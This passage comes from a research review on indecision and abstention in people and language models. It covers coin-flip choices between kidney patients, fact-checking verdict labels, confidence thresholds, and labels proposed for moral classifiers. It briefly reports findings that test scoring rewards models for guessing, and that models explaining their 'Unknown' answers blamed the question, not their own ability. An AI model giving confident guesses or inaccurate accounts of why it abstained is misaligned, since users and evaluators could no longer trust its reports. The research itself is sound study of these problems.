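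The table counts the people for whom each model made the best predictions. The last column shows the probability the model typically gave to a person's actual response when a coin was available. Treating the three responses as equally likely would give 33%.

| Model | Best for, with coin | Best for, forced | Typical probability of the actual response, with coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 | 43% |
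| Large difference | 11 | 31 | 41% |
| Both undesirable | 8 | 1 | 41% |
| Both desirable | 22 | 1 | 44% |
| Conflict | 0 | 2 | 39% |
| Standard choice model | 5 | 4 | 41% |
| Random | 1 | 6 | 33% |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 | 32% |

No single formula fit everyone. Of the five formulas, the small-difference formula fit best for the largest number of people who could flip a coin, but the formula for two desirable options was close behind. The neural network was the best model for the most people, but it did so badly on others that the probability it typically gave to people's responses was lower than a guess would give. It also doesn't explain why anyone was undecided.

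This is fairly weak evidence about why any particular person flipped, because each comparison rests on 20 answers and the formulas' scores are close together. The poor result for conflict may also reflect the formula's design more than how people decide. In almost half of the random pairs, both patients had the same number of dependents or drinks, so the formula could fit those pairs only by predicting a flip or using a threshold that tolerates some conflict.

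Answers from the forced group can't show whether people decline to choose because the difference between patients is small or because it is large. The small-difference and large-difference formulas had identical typical scores in that group, because the data contained no coin flips to separate them. A developer who collects only forced choices may learn whom people prefer, but will learn little about when or why they would rather not decide.

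McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people sometimes flip a coin largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps to avoid responsibility for it. They also mention that people may consider a coin flip fair. Someone who can't weigh age against drinking has withheld judgment about who should get the kidney, but someone who thinks both patients deserve an equal chance has made a moral judgment about how to allocate it. Both give the same response, and separate labels for each reason would distinguish them.

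Interviews give a better idea of how people reach a single choice. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people to explain their decisions about kidney patients aloud. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and several of them wanted more information about the patients. One tried scoring each patient but struggled to choose when the totals were equal. Another resolved "a spot of indecisiveness" by picking whoever would gain the most years of life. A third chose a patient with a child and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey without a third option would have recorded all of these as ordinary preferences.

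The interviews also suggest that indecision depends on the person as well as the pair of patients. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, so a patient with one child and a patient with two were equal in that respect, though they would have differed for someone who counted each child. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasons.

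### Language models with a coin

*Who Gets the Kidney?* gave 14 of McElfresh and colleagues' pairs to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Nine pairs differ in only one feature, and the other five differ in two or more. Each model went through the whole series 60 times, with its earlier answers still in context.

The models almost never flipped the coin, whereas people flipped it on all kinds of pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people. Its low rate and those of the other models can't be explained by a dislike of coins, because the researchers also tried four other wordings of the third option:

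- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

Indecision remained rare under every wording, although the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last option doesn't require a model to leave anything to chance or to say that the patients are equal. Several of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted more information even though they had much fuller descriptions of the patients, but the models rarely asked for it when they had only three facts about each patient.

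Part of this decisiveness may come from the set-up, because a model that has already picked a patient several times may continue the pattern. When the researchers asked about each pair separately, so that a model couldn't see its earlier answers, three models flipped slightly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped on two pairs in which the patients differed only in how much they drank, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so on one.

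Turning up the randomness of the models' word choices had a larger but less meaningful effect. At the highest setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin flip almost every time. They also produced a lot of gibberish, so the researchers repeated the question until they got a clear answer. These coin flips are no more a sign of hesitation than the varying answers models give when asked the same question repeatedly.

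### Training models on people's coin flips

The researchers then tried to teach four smaller models to answer as people do. They trained the models on the first 30 answers from each of the 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' second study, 3,960 in total, and tested them on each person's last 10. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original network unchanged. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer as the person. The last two rows are simple models that learned only from the kidney data.

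| Model | Forced choice, before training | Forced choice, after | With coin, before training | With coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | | 76.6% | | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | | 77.6% | | 64.4% |

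All four models improved by 13 to 21 percentage points. Before training, none of them flipped the coin, so they missed every flip that people made. After training, they flipped it fairly often, but more than 60% of their flips were on pairs for which the person had chosen a patient, and they still missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. *Who Gets the Kidney?* concludes that training increases indecision without fully teaching a model when indecision is appropriate.

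These models learned to flip a coin from examples of people doing so, which means Schuster's comparison of learned abstention with suspended judgment doesn't apply to them. Nothing in the training connects a coin flip to the model's own difficulty in deciding. A model could learn that about three answers in ten are coin flips without learning what makes a choice hard.

### Whether anyone could predict the flips

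The two error figures are less bad than they seem, because the models received data only about the patients, not about who was judging them. Suppose that 60% of people would give the kidney to one patient, 10% to the other, and 30% would flip a coin. Even a model given these exact percentages couldn't determine which of the three groups a particular person belonged to. The table compares two ways such a model could answer.

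| | Always gives the most common answer | Answers in the same proportions as people |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer as the person | 60% | 46% |
| Share of its flips on which the person chose a patient | It never flips | 70% |
| Share of people's flips that it misses | 100% | 70% |

The first model is more accurate but never expresses indecision. The second is as indecisive as the crowd, which lowers its accuracy by 14 points. A developer who selects models by accuracy will therefore tend to remove indecision from all pairs except those where a coin flip is the most common response.

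The second model has complete information about the crowd, yet 70% of its flips still fall where the person made a choice. The task is a little easier with real pairs because people flip more often on some than on others. In McElfresh and colleagues' first study, the share who flipped ranged from 11% to 56% across pairs. A model that matched these shares exactly on all 15 pairs would still misplace about 65% of its flips and miss about 65% of people's. By this standard, misplacing just over 60% of flips would be respectable. Missing more than 75% of people's flips is worse, and suggests that the trained models flipped less often than people did.

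It would be fairer to compare how often a model flips the coin on a pair with how many people do. The second study doesn't allow this because each person with a coin saw different pairs. The first does, since 62 people judged every pair, but it has only 15 pairs.

Knowing who is answering seems to help. *Who Gets the Kidney?* also trained a separate decision tree and small neural network on 20 answers from each person, then tested them on that person's other 20. When people could choose a coin flip, the trees matched 71.1% of answers and the networks 76.1%, compared with 64.4% and 66.6% for the versions trained on everyone together. When people had to choose a patient, the networks improved less and the trees did slightly worse. The comparison is rough because the tests used different numbers of answers, but it suggests that people differ more in when they flip than in whom they prefer. Ren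 and colleagues found something similar when they let a model learn each annotator's habits.

However, high accuracy doesn't prove that these personal models can predict when someone will flip the coin, because 26 of the 132 people never flipped it, which made their choices on that point easy to predict. Large language models didn't benefit much from the same information. Given 20 of a person's answers as examples in the prompt, eight models matched 43% to 54% of the remaining answers when a coin was available, and two of them did worse than they had without the examples.

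Even a perfect model of one person might not predict that person's next answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people chose between kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' features and positions shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other. An earlier, smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also repeated pairs over two weeks and found that people were less consistent on the ones they considered difficult.

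Some people in the larger study came to use fewer features over time, which could be due to reflection. Others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because of tiredness or inattention. Models predicted the least stable people's answers less accurately, and it isn't obvious which of a person's conflicting answers a model should predict.

Neither study gave participants the option of flipping a coin, so they don't directly measure whether indecision is stable. But someone who chooses patient A one day and patient B another would be likely to flip a coin if given the option, and may well flip on one day and choose on another. Some of the flips that the trained models missed were probably unpredictable from any description of the patients. This is a good reason not to expect a model to reproduce each person's indecision, but a model should still learn which pairs most people would rather leave to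 chance.

### Newer models that prefer chance

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested newer models than *Who Gets the Kidney?*, which all three had also worked on, and found almost the opposite. In its scenario, two patients need a kidney, but only patient B has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug abuse. The options were to give the kidney to A, to give it to B, or to decide randomly. In an earlier study with people, 67.6% chose A and 3.2% chose B, so about 29% left it to chance.

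The researchers tested 12 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19 versions. Most versions decided randomly nearly every time. Versions with reasoning chose A in 9.4% of their answers, and those without it in 24.7%. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never decided randomly, and GPT-5.4 mini was the closest to people overall but gave the kidney to B about 20% of the time.

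Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2025 results to the story. The two patients are identical except for a behaviour whose medical effects are described as equal, and the models don't base a choice on the difference that remains. This explanation is plausible, especially since three of the older models always flipped on some pairs that differed only in drinking when they weren't shown their previous answers. But most of the older models chose the lighter drinker in such pairs. The studies used different stories as well as different models, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from newer training.

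The wording of the third option mattered somewhat. Across the models, it was selected in 79.3% of answers when worded as "decide randomly", 77.8% as "leave it to chance", 73.5% as "flip a coin" and 59.1% as "decline to choose". If these answers were mainly a way to avoid choosing, "decline to choose" should have been selected most often. Its lower share suggests that many of the answers expressed a preference for giving both patients an equal chance.

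Other answers support this. The models and people rated patient B almost equally responsible for the harmful behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But the models gave an average of 5.6 out of 7 to the statement that deciding based on that behaviour would be unfair, while people gave 3.9. When a model rated B highly responsible but still decided randomly, it usually acknowledged the responsibility in its written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment.

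A model's written reasoning can be misleading, and training that discourages models from appearing biased could have produced both the random choices and the talk of fairness. Hosseini and colleagues accept that such training probably contributes, but argue that it isn't the whole explanation, partly because the preference for chance doesn't weaken when models reason for longer. Whatever causes the preference, calling it unfair to favour A is a moral judgement, and the model's coin flip puts that judgement into practice.

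Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 decided randomly every time when smoking had contributed to kidney disease or lung cancer. But it chose the non-smoker 85% of the time in a version about hip replacements, where smoking hadn't caused the condition but made recovery from surgery harder. Most models didn't make this switch. Claude Haiku's earlier random decisions look more like ties than an inability to compare the patients, because a medical advantage was enough to change its choice.

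## Separate labels for conflict and missing evidence

When someone flips a coin between two kidney patients, the flip doesn't show why they declined to choose. Some fact-checking datasets do record a reason, with one label for claims with conflicting evidence and another for claims with too little evidence. Researchers can use these labels to test whether a model distinguishes the two cases and whether its confidence reflects them.

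Xu (2026) tested this with language models in *Cherry-pick Override*. Each model read a claim and evidence collected by human annotators, then returned one of four labels. The instructions specified when to use each label.

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | The evidence consistently supports the claim |
| REFUTES | The evidence consistently refutes the claim |
| CONFLICTING | The evidence points both ways, or the claim is true only if one ignores the context it leaves out |
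| INSUFFICIENT | The evidence doesn't address the claim or isn't enough to settle it |

Xu calls CONFLICTING and INSUFFICIENT non-directional verdicts because they neither support nor refute the claim. The study mainly examines the error of answering SUPPORTS or REFUTES when the reference label is non-directional. If the reference label is CONFLICTING, Xu calls this error a cherry-pick override, since the answer agrees with one part of the evidence despite the other part.

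The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. Xu tested a panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini) that decided by majority vote, and four newer models individually.

| Model | Took a side on conflicting claims (150) | Took a side with insufficient evidence (35) | Correct on one-sided claims (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17.1% | 78% |
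| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 79% |

A low error rate on conflicting claims doesn't always mean better judgment. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate of the four single models, but it also labelled 18% of the one-sided claims CONFLICTING. In the panel, voting hid some of the uncertainty. In 13 of 27 errors with complete votes, one of the three models had chosen a non-directional label and the other two outvoted it.

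These rates are low for this kind of task because the instructions pushed the models towards CONFLICTING. The instructions listed four situations that call for the label, told the models not to reduce mixed evidence to REFUTES, and gave three worked examples, all conflicting. When Xu replaced them with a short neutral description of each label, the four single models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Xu also switched off or minimized step-by-step reasoning where possible. More reasoning may not have helped, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that it made models abstain less.

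### What a confidence threshold misses

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The panel answered REFUTES with a mean confidence of 0.96, so the answer would have passed a minimum confidence threshold of 0.75 or even 0.95.

The panel's calibration error on one-sided claims was only 0.07, so it wasn't generally overconfident. But a model can be confident that one side of the evidence is stronger even when the other side also has some merit, so high confidence doesn't rule out a conflict. The panel's mean confidence was 0.902 when it wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim and 0.933 when it judged a one-sided claim correctly.

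Xu's totals show what happens if the panel takes a side only when its mean confidence is at least 0.90:

| | No threshold | Threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on one-sided claims | 78 | 65 |
| Sides taken on conflicting claims | 28 | 16 |
| Other errors | 7 | 1 |

The threshold stops 12 of the 28 errors on conflicting claims but also blocks 13 correct verdicts. It does much better on the other errors, in nearly all of which the model took a side with insufficient evidence. Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this difference if missing evidence lowers a model's confidence more than mixed evidence does.

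A stricter threshold removes more errors but also many more correct verdicts. In a second dataset, each conflicting claim comes with one sentence that supports it and one that refutes it. The panel took a side on 30% of these claims and was right about 74% of the one-sided claims. With a threshold of 0.95, the figures fell to 6% and 41%.

The probability of the verdict word was even less informative. Xu examined it in gpt-oss-120b, which wrote a short explanation before its verdict. The model gave its chosen word a probability of at least 0.9999 every time. In all 57 of its errors on conflicting claims in this run, CONFLICTING wasn't among the twenty most likely options. The explanation already favored one verdict, so the probability couldn't show whether CONFLICTING had been a plausible option earlier.

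Xu had a model split each claim into parts and mark whether the evidence on each part was supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. This check flagged 13 of the panel's 28 errors on conflicting claims, but also 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. Combining it with confidence ranked likely errors better than confidence alone. When the check alone determined the verdict, accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 39%, because it couldn't distinguish minor complications from ones that matter to the claim.

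### Recognizing a conflict and still taking a side

A model might take a side because it fails to detect that the evidence is mixed. To test this, Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without its earlier verdict or the four labels. Xu then asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required the model to quote a passage for each.

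GPT-5.6 Terra detected the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Xu set aside the results for the other two models because those models often failed to detect conflicts in claims they had labelled CONFLICTING.

The models could therefore identify most of these conflicts when asked about them. This doesn't prove they had recognized the conflicts while choosing the verdict, since the new question directed their attention to them. Xu tested this more directly in another experiment by having the models list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its own list included evidence against the side it took.

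Making the list reduced Terra's errors, but partly by making it report conflict more often in general. It took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but wrongly labelled 11 more one-sided claims CONFLICTING. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b also improved, with fewer or no extra false CONFLICTING labels. Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

### How far to trust the reference labels

All these error rates depend on the datasets' labels, which nobody has independently checked for this purpose. Xu planned a review by two people but completed only a trial on 20 claims. One reviewer found three claims on which the conflict should stand, and the other found two different ones. On a separate reading, nine of the 20 claims were too vague to be clearly true or false, for instance because they gave no date or used a word such as "unfair" without giving a standard.

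The definition of CONFLICTING is also broad. The instructions give as one example a claim that a country had 75,000 flu deaths in 2019 and almost none in 2020, when the first figure is wrong and the second is right. Many people would call this claim false, because half of it is. Similarly, someone who reads "face masks cause hypoxia" as a statement about people in general could defend the panel's answer. The study gives good evidence that models depart from the labels they were told to use, but weaker evidence that they misjudge what the evidence shows.

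### Rewards for guessing

One possible reason models avoid non-directional labels is that their training and testing reward guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p > 0 of being right therefore averages p points by guessing and none by abstaining, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

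They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before answering. Guessing then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs three points. A model that is 52% sure expects 0.52 points from guessing under ordinary scoring but loses 0.92 points on average under the new rule. This is Chow's rule again, with the cost of an error written into the question.

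*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested the effect of scoring. Each of four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, in Gemini 3 Pro's case from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a reward for abstaining equivalent to a one-point penalty per error, the same method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a change that makes the model more reliable.

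Xu mentions this explanation but didn't test it, and it fits the fact-checking results only in part. CONFLICTING is the correct answer on 150 of the claims, so an accuracy score would reward it there, whereas an "I don't know" earns nothing. For the explanation to hold, models would have to carry over a habit of taking sides from other tests. It also concerns models that guess because they are unsure, but the panel was very sure about the face masks. The explanation is more convincing for claims with insufficient evidence, where a model may have to guess in order to take a side.

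Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete. A penalty for errors can make a model abstain more often, but it doesn't make the model distinguish a conflict from a lack of evidence.

### Three labels for moral questions

A moral classifier could use the labels "conflicting considerations" and "missing facts" alongside "wrong" and "permissible". It would also need "outside competence", for questions that it has no good basis for judging but that somebody else may be able to answer. Suppose the classifier gives each of the following three actions a probability of about 0.48 of being wrong. With a threshold, it would return the same blank output for all three.

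The input "Refusing to give my brother his car keys" leaves out whether he has been drinking. The classifier gives "wrong" a probability of 0.05 if he has and 0.90 if he is sober. It assigns the two cases equal probability, so the average is 0.475. The useful output is "missing facts", followed by the question of whether he has been drinking, since either answer would produce a confident verdict.

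An example of conflicting considerations is "Telling a friend I liked her poems, when I didn't, to protect her feelings." The user adds that the friend writes only for pleasure, hasn't asked for criticism and would be hurt by the truth. The probability hardly changes, because honesty still counts against the lie and kindness in its favour. The classifier should name both considerations and report that it can't establish which matters more. Asking for more facts would mislead the user into thinking that one of them will settle the question.

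"Breaking a religious fast early because I have a headache" is outside the classifier's competence. Its training data came from American crowdworkers and contains almost nothing about this fast. The user may have supplied every relevant fact, and somebody who knows the tradition might find no conflict and answer at once. The classifier should refer the user to such a person.

A developer could look for these differences by testing more than one probability:

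| Action | Probability of "wrong" | After adding likely facts | In separately trained networks | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the car keys | 0.48 | 0.05 or 0.90 | Much the same | Missing facts |
| Praising the poems | 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.50 | Much the same | Conflicting considerations |
| Breaking the fast | 0.48 | Not reliable | 0.05 to 0.95 | Outside competence |

It makes sense to check competence first, because a classifier without information about the fast can't identify which facts matter to it. Missing facts come next, since they may remove an apparent conflict. The row for the poems is the least certain, because a stable probability near the middle could also mean that half the crowd calls such lies wrong and half calls them fine, without anyone feeling torn. If the face masks example is typical, a classifier may also give a confident verdict on an action despite serious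 considerations on both sides. A "conflicting" label therefore needs evidence about the considerations themselves as well as the probability.

### What carries over from fact-checking

A moral classifier makes the same error when it answers "wrong" or "permissible" and the reference label takes no side. The developer also has to count the opposite error, where the classifier takes no side but the reference label does. Otherwise, a classifier that never gave a verdict would get a perfect score. In Xu's study, for example, the panel labelled 17 of the 100 one-sided claims CONFLICTING.

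The requirement to quote evidence for both sides could also be adapted to moral classifiers. A classifier that reports a conflict would have to name a consideration on each side, and one that reports missing facts would have to state the question it needs answered and the verdict that would follow from each answer. Users could then check the label.

There is reason to check the label a classifier gives when it abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes models that chose "Unknown" when a question offered it, but got about 66% of the same questions right once the option was removed, compared with 50% for guessing. A model would score about 66% if it could answer a third of the questions and guessed on the rest, so many of the abstentions may have been sensible. But when asked why they had abstained, the models cited the question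 rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. A moral classifier that chooses its own label might similarly report "missing facts" when the real problem is its training.

A moral conflict requires more than having considerations on both sides. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to list the values, rights and duties that bear on an action and to mark whether each supports or opposes it. For honking ten times at a driver who cut in, the model lists courtesy and respect for others against honking, and safety and a "duty to express displeasure" in favour, though few people would call this a hard case. Likewise, in the kidney study, a formula that predicted coin flips from conflicting features was not the best fit for anyone who had the option to flip.

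The label should therefore apply only when neither side clearly outweighs the other. Fact-checkers face a similar problem when they decide whether a qualification is important enough to count. But weighing honesty against a friend's feelings is itself a moral judgment, and someone who thinks small kind lies are obviously fine will reject the label for the poems. Applying "conflicting considerations" requires judging how much each consideration matters, even though the label leaves open whether the action is right.

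More evidence could often resolve a factual conflict. For example, a careful study might establish whether N-95 masks are dangerous for people with lung disease. But the conflict over the poems can remain even when every fact is known. The same is true of the dilemmas in *Geometry of Values* (2026), each of which sets two of three principles (honesty, fairness and respect for autonomy) against each other. Neither option counts as correct until someone states which principle has priority. A classifier could ask the user for that priority, but its answer would then be conditional, such as "wrong if honesty comes first". A strict utilitarian, however, would say that even in these dilemmas the facts about everyone's welfare determine which option is right, unless the options tie.

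"Missing facts" also needs a tighter definition than INSUFFICIENT. A fact-checker can ask whether a fixed set of evidence settles a claim, but a one-line description of an action always leaves something out. In an example from *ClarifyDelphi*, offering someone a cup of coffee is fine if the person is a colleague but irresponsible if it is a toddler. Since people rarely offer coffee to toddlers, the classifier should still call it permissible. The "missing facts" label makes sense only if the missing details are reasonably likely to change the verdict.

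"Outside competence" has no equivalent among the fact-checking labels, and annotators couldn't assign it by reading the action. Whether a classifier is competent to judge the fast depends on what that classifier has learned, so the same action can need different reference labels for two systems. A developer would have to compare each system's verdicts with those of people who know the subject, and assign the label in areas where the system does badly.

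### Moral datasets with similar labels

No published moral dataset appears to have all three labels, but several have parts of them. ValuePrism, a dataset by Sorensen and colleagues, comes closest to labeling conflicts. It lists 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations and marks whether each one supports the action, opposes it or could do either depending on context. GPT-4 generated the lists, and all three human checkers approved 91% of the entries in a sample. However, each mark applies to a single consideration, and the dataset doesn't record whether the considerations balance.

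For missing facts, *ClarifyDelphi* collected questions from five people about each of 6,425 situations. About "tipping people decently", they asked, among other things, whether the service was good and whether the person could afford it. To evaluate its system's questions, the project asked people to judge the situation and then think of an answer that would reverse their judgment. This is close to the test needed for a "missing facts" label, but it doesn't measure how likely such an answer is.

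Reddit's INFO votes are direct labels for missing facts, and Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 newer posts from a forum that uses them. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) defines INFO for its models as a label for posts that never clarify the details the judgment depends on, which is close to the definition a classifier would need.

AbstentionBench covers more of the reasons for not answering, but Kirichenko and colleagues give ambiguous moral choices, missing context and questions with unknown answers the same label, "should abstain". A researcher could partly recover the reason from the dataset each question came from. That wouldn't help within the moral questions, because those labelled "should abstain" all involve an ambiguous choice. To compare the reasons on moral questions alone, researchers would have to collect new judgments in which people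 considering the same action can give a verdict, report a conflict or ask for a missing fact.

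## What the cases share, and whether a verdict lies behind an abstention

Until someone collects such judgments, researchers have to infer the reason for an abstention from how the system works. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What triggers the non-answer | What it is about | Can anyone recover a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong classifier with a threshold | Confidence falls below a minimum | The system's own verdict | Yes, usually the more probable label |
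| Delphi's "discretionary" | The label beats two others | The action | The label is already a verdict (permission) |
| Forecast of a divided Reddit vote | The predicted votes split | Other people's votes | Only the majority's verdict, if there is a majority |
| INFO vote | A reader wants another fact | The facts of the post | Only if the comment also leans one way |
| Language model on an ambiguous dilemma | Its answers vary across repeats or wordings | The two options | Each answer takes a side, but the answers conflict |
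| Coin flip between kidney patients | A person or model picks the third option | The two patients | Often a preference |
| CONFLICTING or INSUFFICIENT | A model picks the label after reading evidence | The evidence for a claim | Possibly, by removing the label |

Delphi's label and the vote forecast aren't really abstentions, since the label marks the action as permissible and the forecast is about voters. But in every row, the output could come from more than one underlying state. A coin flip, for example, could come from a belief in equal chances or from an inability to compare the patients.

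There are at least four ways to look for a hidden verdict: force a choice, move the threshold, add facts, and reverse the question.

### Forcing a choice

A developer can remove the option to abstain and check whether the resulting answers beat chance. In the example of 1,000 actions, the classifier abstained on 200, and 70% of the labels it withheld matched the crowd's. Coin flips would match at least that many less than once in ten million tries. If the classifier had abstained on only 20 actions, coin flips would match 70% or more about 6% of the time, so the test needs a reasonably large batch.

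The right baseline can be higher than 50%. If the crowd called 140 of the 200 rejected actions wrong, a classifier that always answered "wrong" would also score 70%, without distinguishing between the actions at all. The developer should check whether the classifier says "wrong" more often about actions the crowd condemned than about those it allowed.

Beating chance shows that the system has information, but not that it has reached a verdict. Someone in what Friedman calls "committed indecision" might also guess right 70% of the time. Conversely, a system with firm but mistaken views could score no better than chance.

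People who flipped a coin between kidney patients would apparently have split about 71 to 29 if forced to choose, which means many of them had a preference. Similarly, language models that answered "Unknown" to two-way questions got about 66% of them right when that option was removed. Delphi would probably call eating apples "positive" if it couldn't say "discretionary", but this would only replace a judgment that eating apples is allowed with approval of it.

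The dying mother's request has no agreed correct answer, and neither does a claim whose evidence really conflicts, so the model's answers can't be scored and compared with chance. The test therefore can't be used for many of the cases where abstaining makes most sense. A researcher can still check whether the model picks the same side under every wording, which would at least show that its choice is stable.

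### Moving the threshold

Lowering a classifier's minimum confidence to 0.5 turns every abstention into a label. This happens whatever the action is, so it shows how the programmer built the system, not whether the system had reached a verdict. How far the threshold has to move is more informative. With a minimum of 0.75, an action at 0.74 needs almost no change, and it seems natural to say that the system had a verdict and withheld it. The case for saying this about the birthday dinner, at 0.52, is much weaker because the minimum would have to drop by 0.23.

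When abstention is a trained label, there is no threshold to adjust, but a developer can reduce the label's probability until another label wins. Suppose a network gives "no judgment" 0.40, "wrong" 0.35 and "permissible" 0.25. Cutting the first figure by an eighth makes it equal to the second. If the figures are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the developer has to divide the first by more than 30. With "no judgment" excluded, "wrong" gets a similar share of the remaining probability in both networks (58% and 60%), but in the second network the adjustment creates a verdict rather than revealing one.

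Something similar happens with people in the kidney formulas, where λ sets how attractive flipping a coin is. For the person who valued patient B more but usually flipped because B drank, lowering λ from 0.4 to −3 raises the chance of choosing B from 19% to 78%, although their opinion of the two patients hasn't changed.

For language models, the nearest control is the randomness of their word choice. If a model has a 52% probability of refusing to help the dying mother, setting the randomness to zero makes it refuse every time. Its refusals then look like conviction only because the developer has stopped it from giving its other answer.

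The control can also be applied too late. In Xu's fact-checking study, gpt-oss-120b was almost certain of its label by the time it had written its explanation, so a modest discount would not have produced a different one. To find out whether the model had favored another label earlier, a researcher would have to interrupt the explanation at several points and ask for a label each time.

### Adding facts

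A considered state should change in response to relevant facts but not irrelevant ones. To test this with the birthday dinner, a researcher could add that the friend had planned the evening for months, that the work was an emergency at a hospital, or that the restaurant was Italian. Someone who has withheld judgment might move towards "wrong" after hearing the first fact and towards "permissible" after the second, but the third shouldn't matter. The researcher should also repeat the original question unchanged, because some models change their verdicts on identical requests.

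Language models have given mixed results on the parts of this test that researchers have tried. Most models became more willing to break a moral rule when the hostages were the user's own family, which is at least an understandable moral reason. But in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts that nobody was at fault often changed after edits that gave little reason to change them.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify what information they lack. Six language models and a group of ordinary people read short moral stories, listed the features that mattered, and named any further information that would help. Then 590 raters compared the answers in pairs. On stories from earlier studies, raters judged four of the models slightly better than the people at naming further information. The best model would win about 55% of comparisons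 with a human answer, and the researchers had picked the strongest human response to each story for these comparisons.

The researchers then wrote new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, adding a fact as a separate sentence signals that it is important, so it would be better for testers to put the fact in the middle of the story.

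A state can fail this test and still be suspended judgment, since people can remain agnostic after losing their reasons to be. They may also suspend judgment for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In one of Friedman's examples, a person thinks it morally corrupt to have any beliefs about Middle East politics, and no fact about the region would remove that reason. A chatbot trained never to take sides on abortion resembles this person more than someone who is torn.

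Adding facts can also help distinguish a tie from an inability to compare, as adding a medical advantage to the hip-replacement story did for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Negation and conditionals

The philosophical dispute about the word "not" suggests a further test. Someone who thinks it is permissible to skip the dinner won't call skipping it wrong, and neither will someone who has withheld judgment, but the two will answer other questions differently.

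| Question | Judges it permissible | Withholds judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to skip the dinner? | No | Can't say |
| Is it permissible to skip it? | Yes | Can't say |
| If skipping it is permissible, she owes no apology. Does she owe one? | No | Can't say |

The "can't say" answers should change when an argument settles the matter. Suppose the undecided person accepts that if skipping the dinner is wrong, persuading a colleague to skip it is wrong too. If she then decides that persuading the colleague isn't wrong, she should conclude that skipping the dinner isn't wrong either. If she still answered "can't say", that would be more like a refusal to discuss the dinner than indecision.

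Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, gives a reason for the symmetry in the first two rows. People believe *that* something is so but suspend judgment about *whether* it is so. On this view, they suspend judgment on a question, not a statement. "Whether skipping the dinner is wrong" and "whether it is not wrong" have the same two answers, so someone undecided about one should be undecided about the other. Permission is a commitment to one of the answers, so it lacks this symmetry.

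A classifier with a minimum confidence of 0.75 passes the first two rows without understanding negation, because 0.52 and 0.48 are both below that minimum. It can't attempt the third row because it accepts only descriptions of actions. Delphi fails a related check because its labels for torturing and not torturing a prisoner contradict each other. Delphi's yes/no mode can't pass either, because it has to agree or disagree with each statement.

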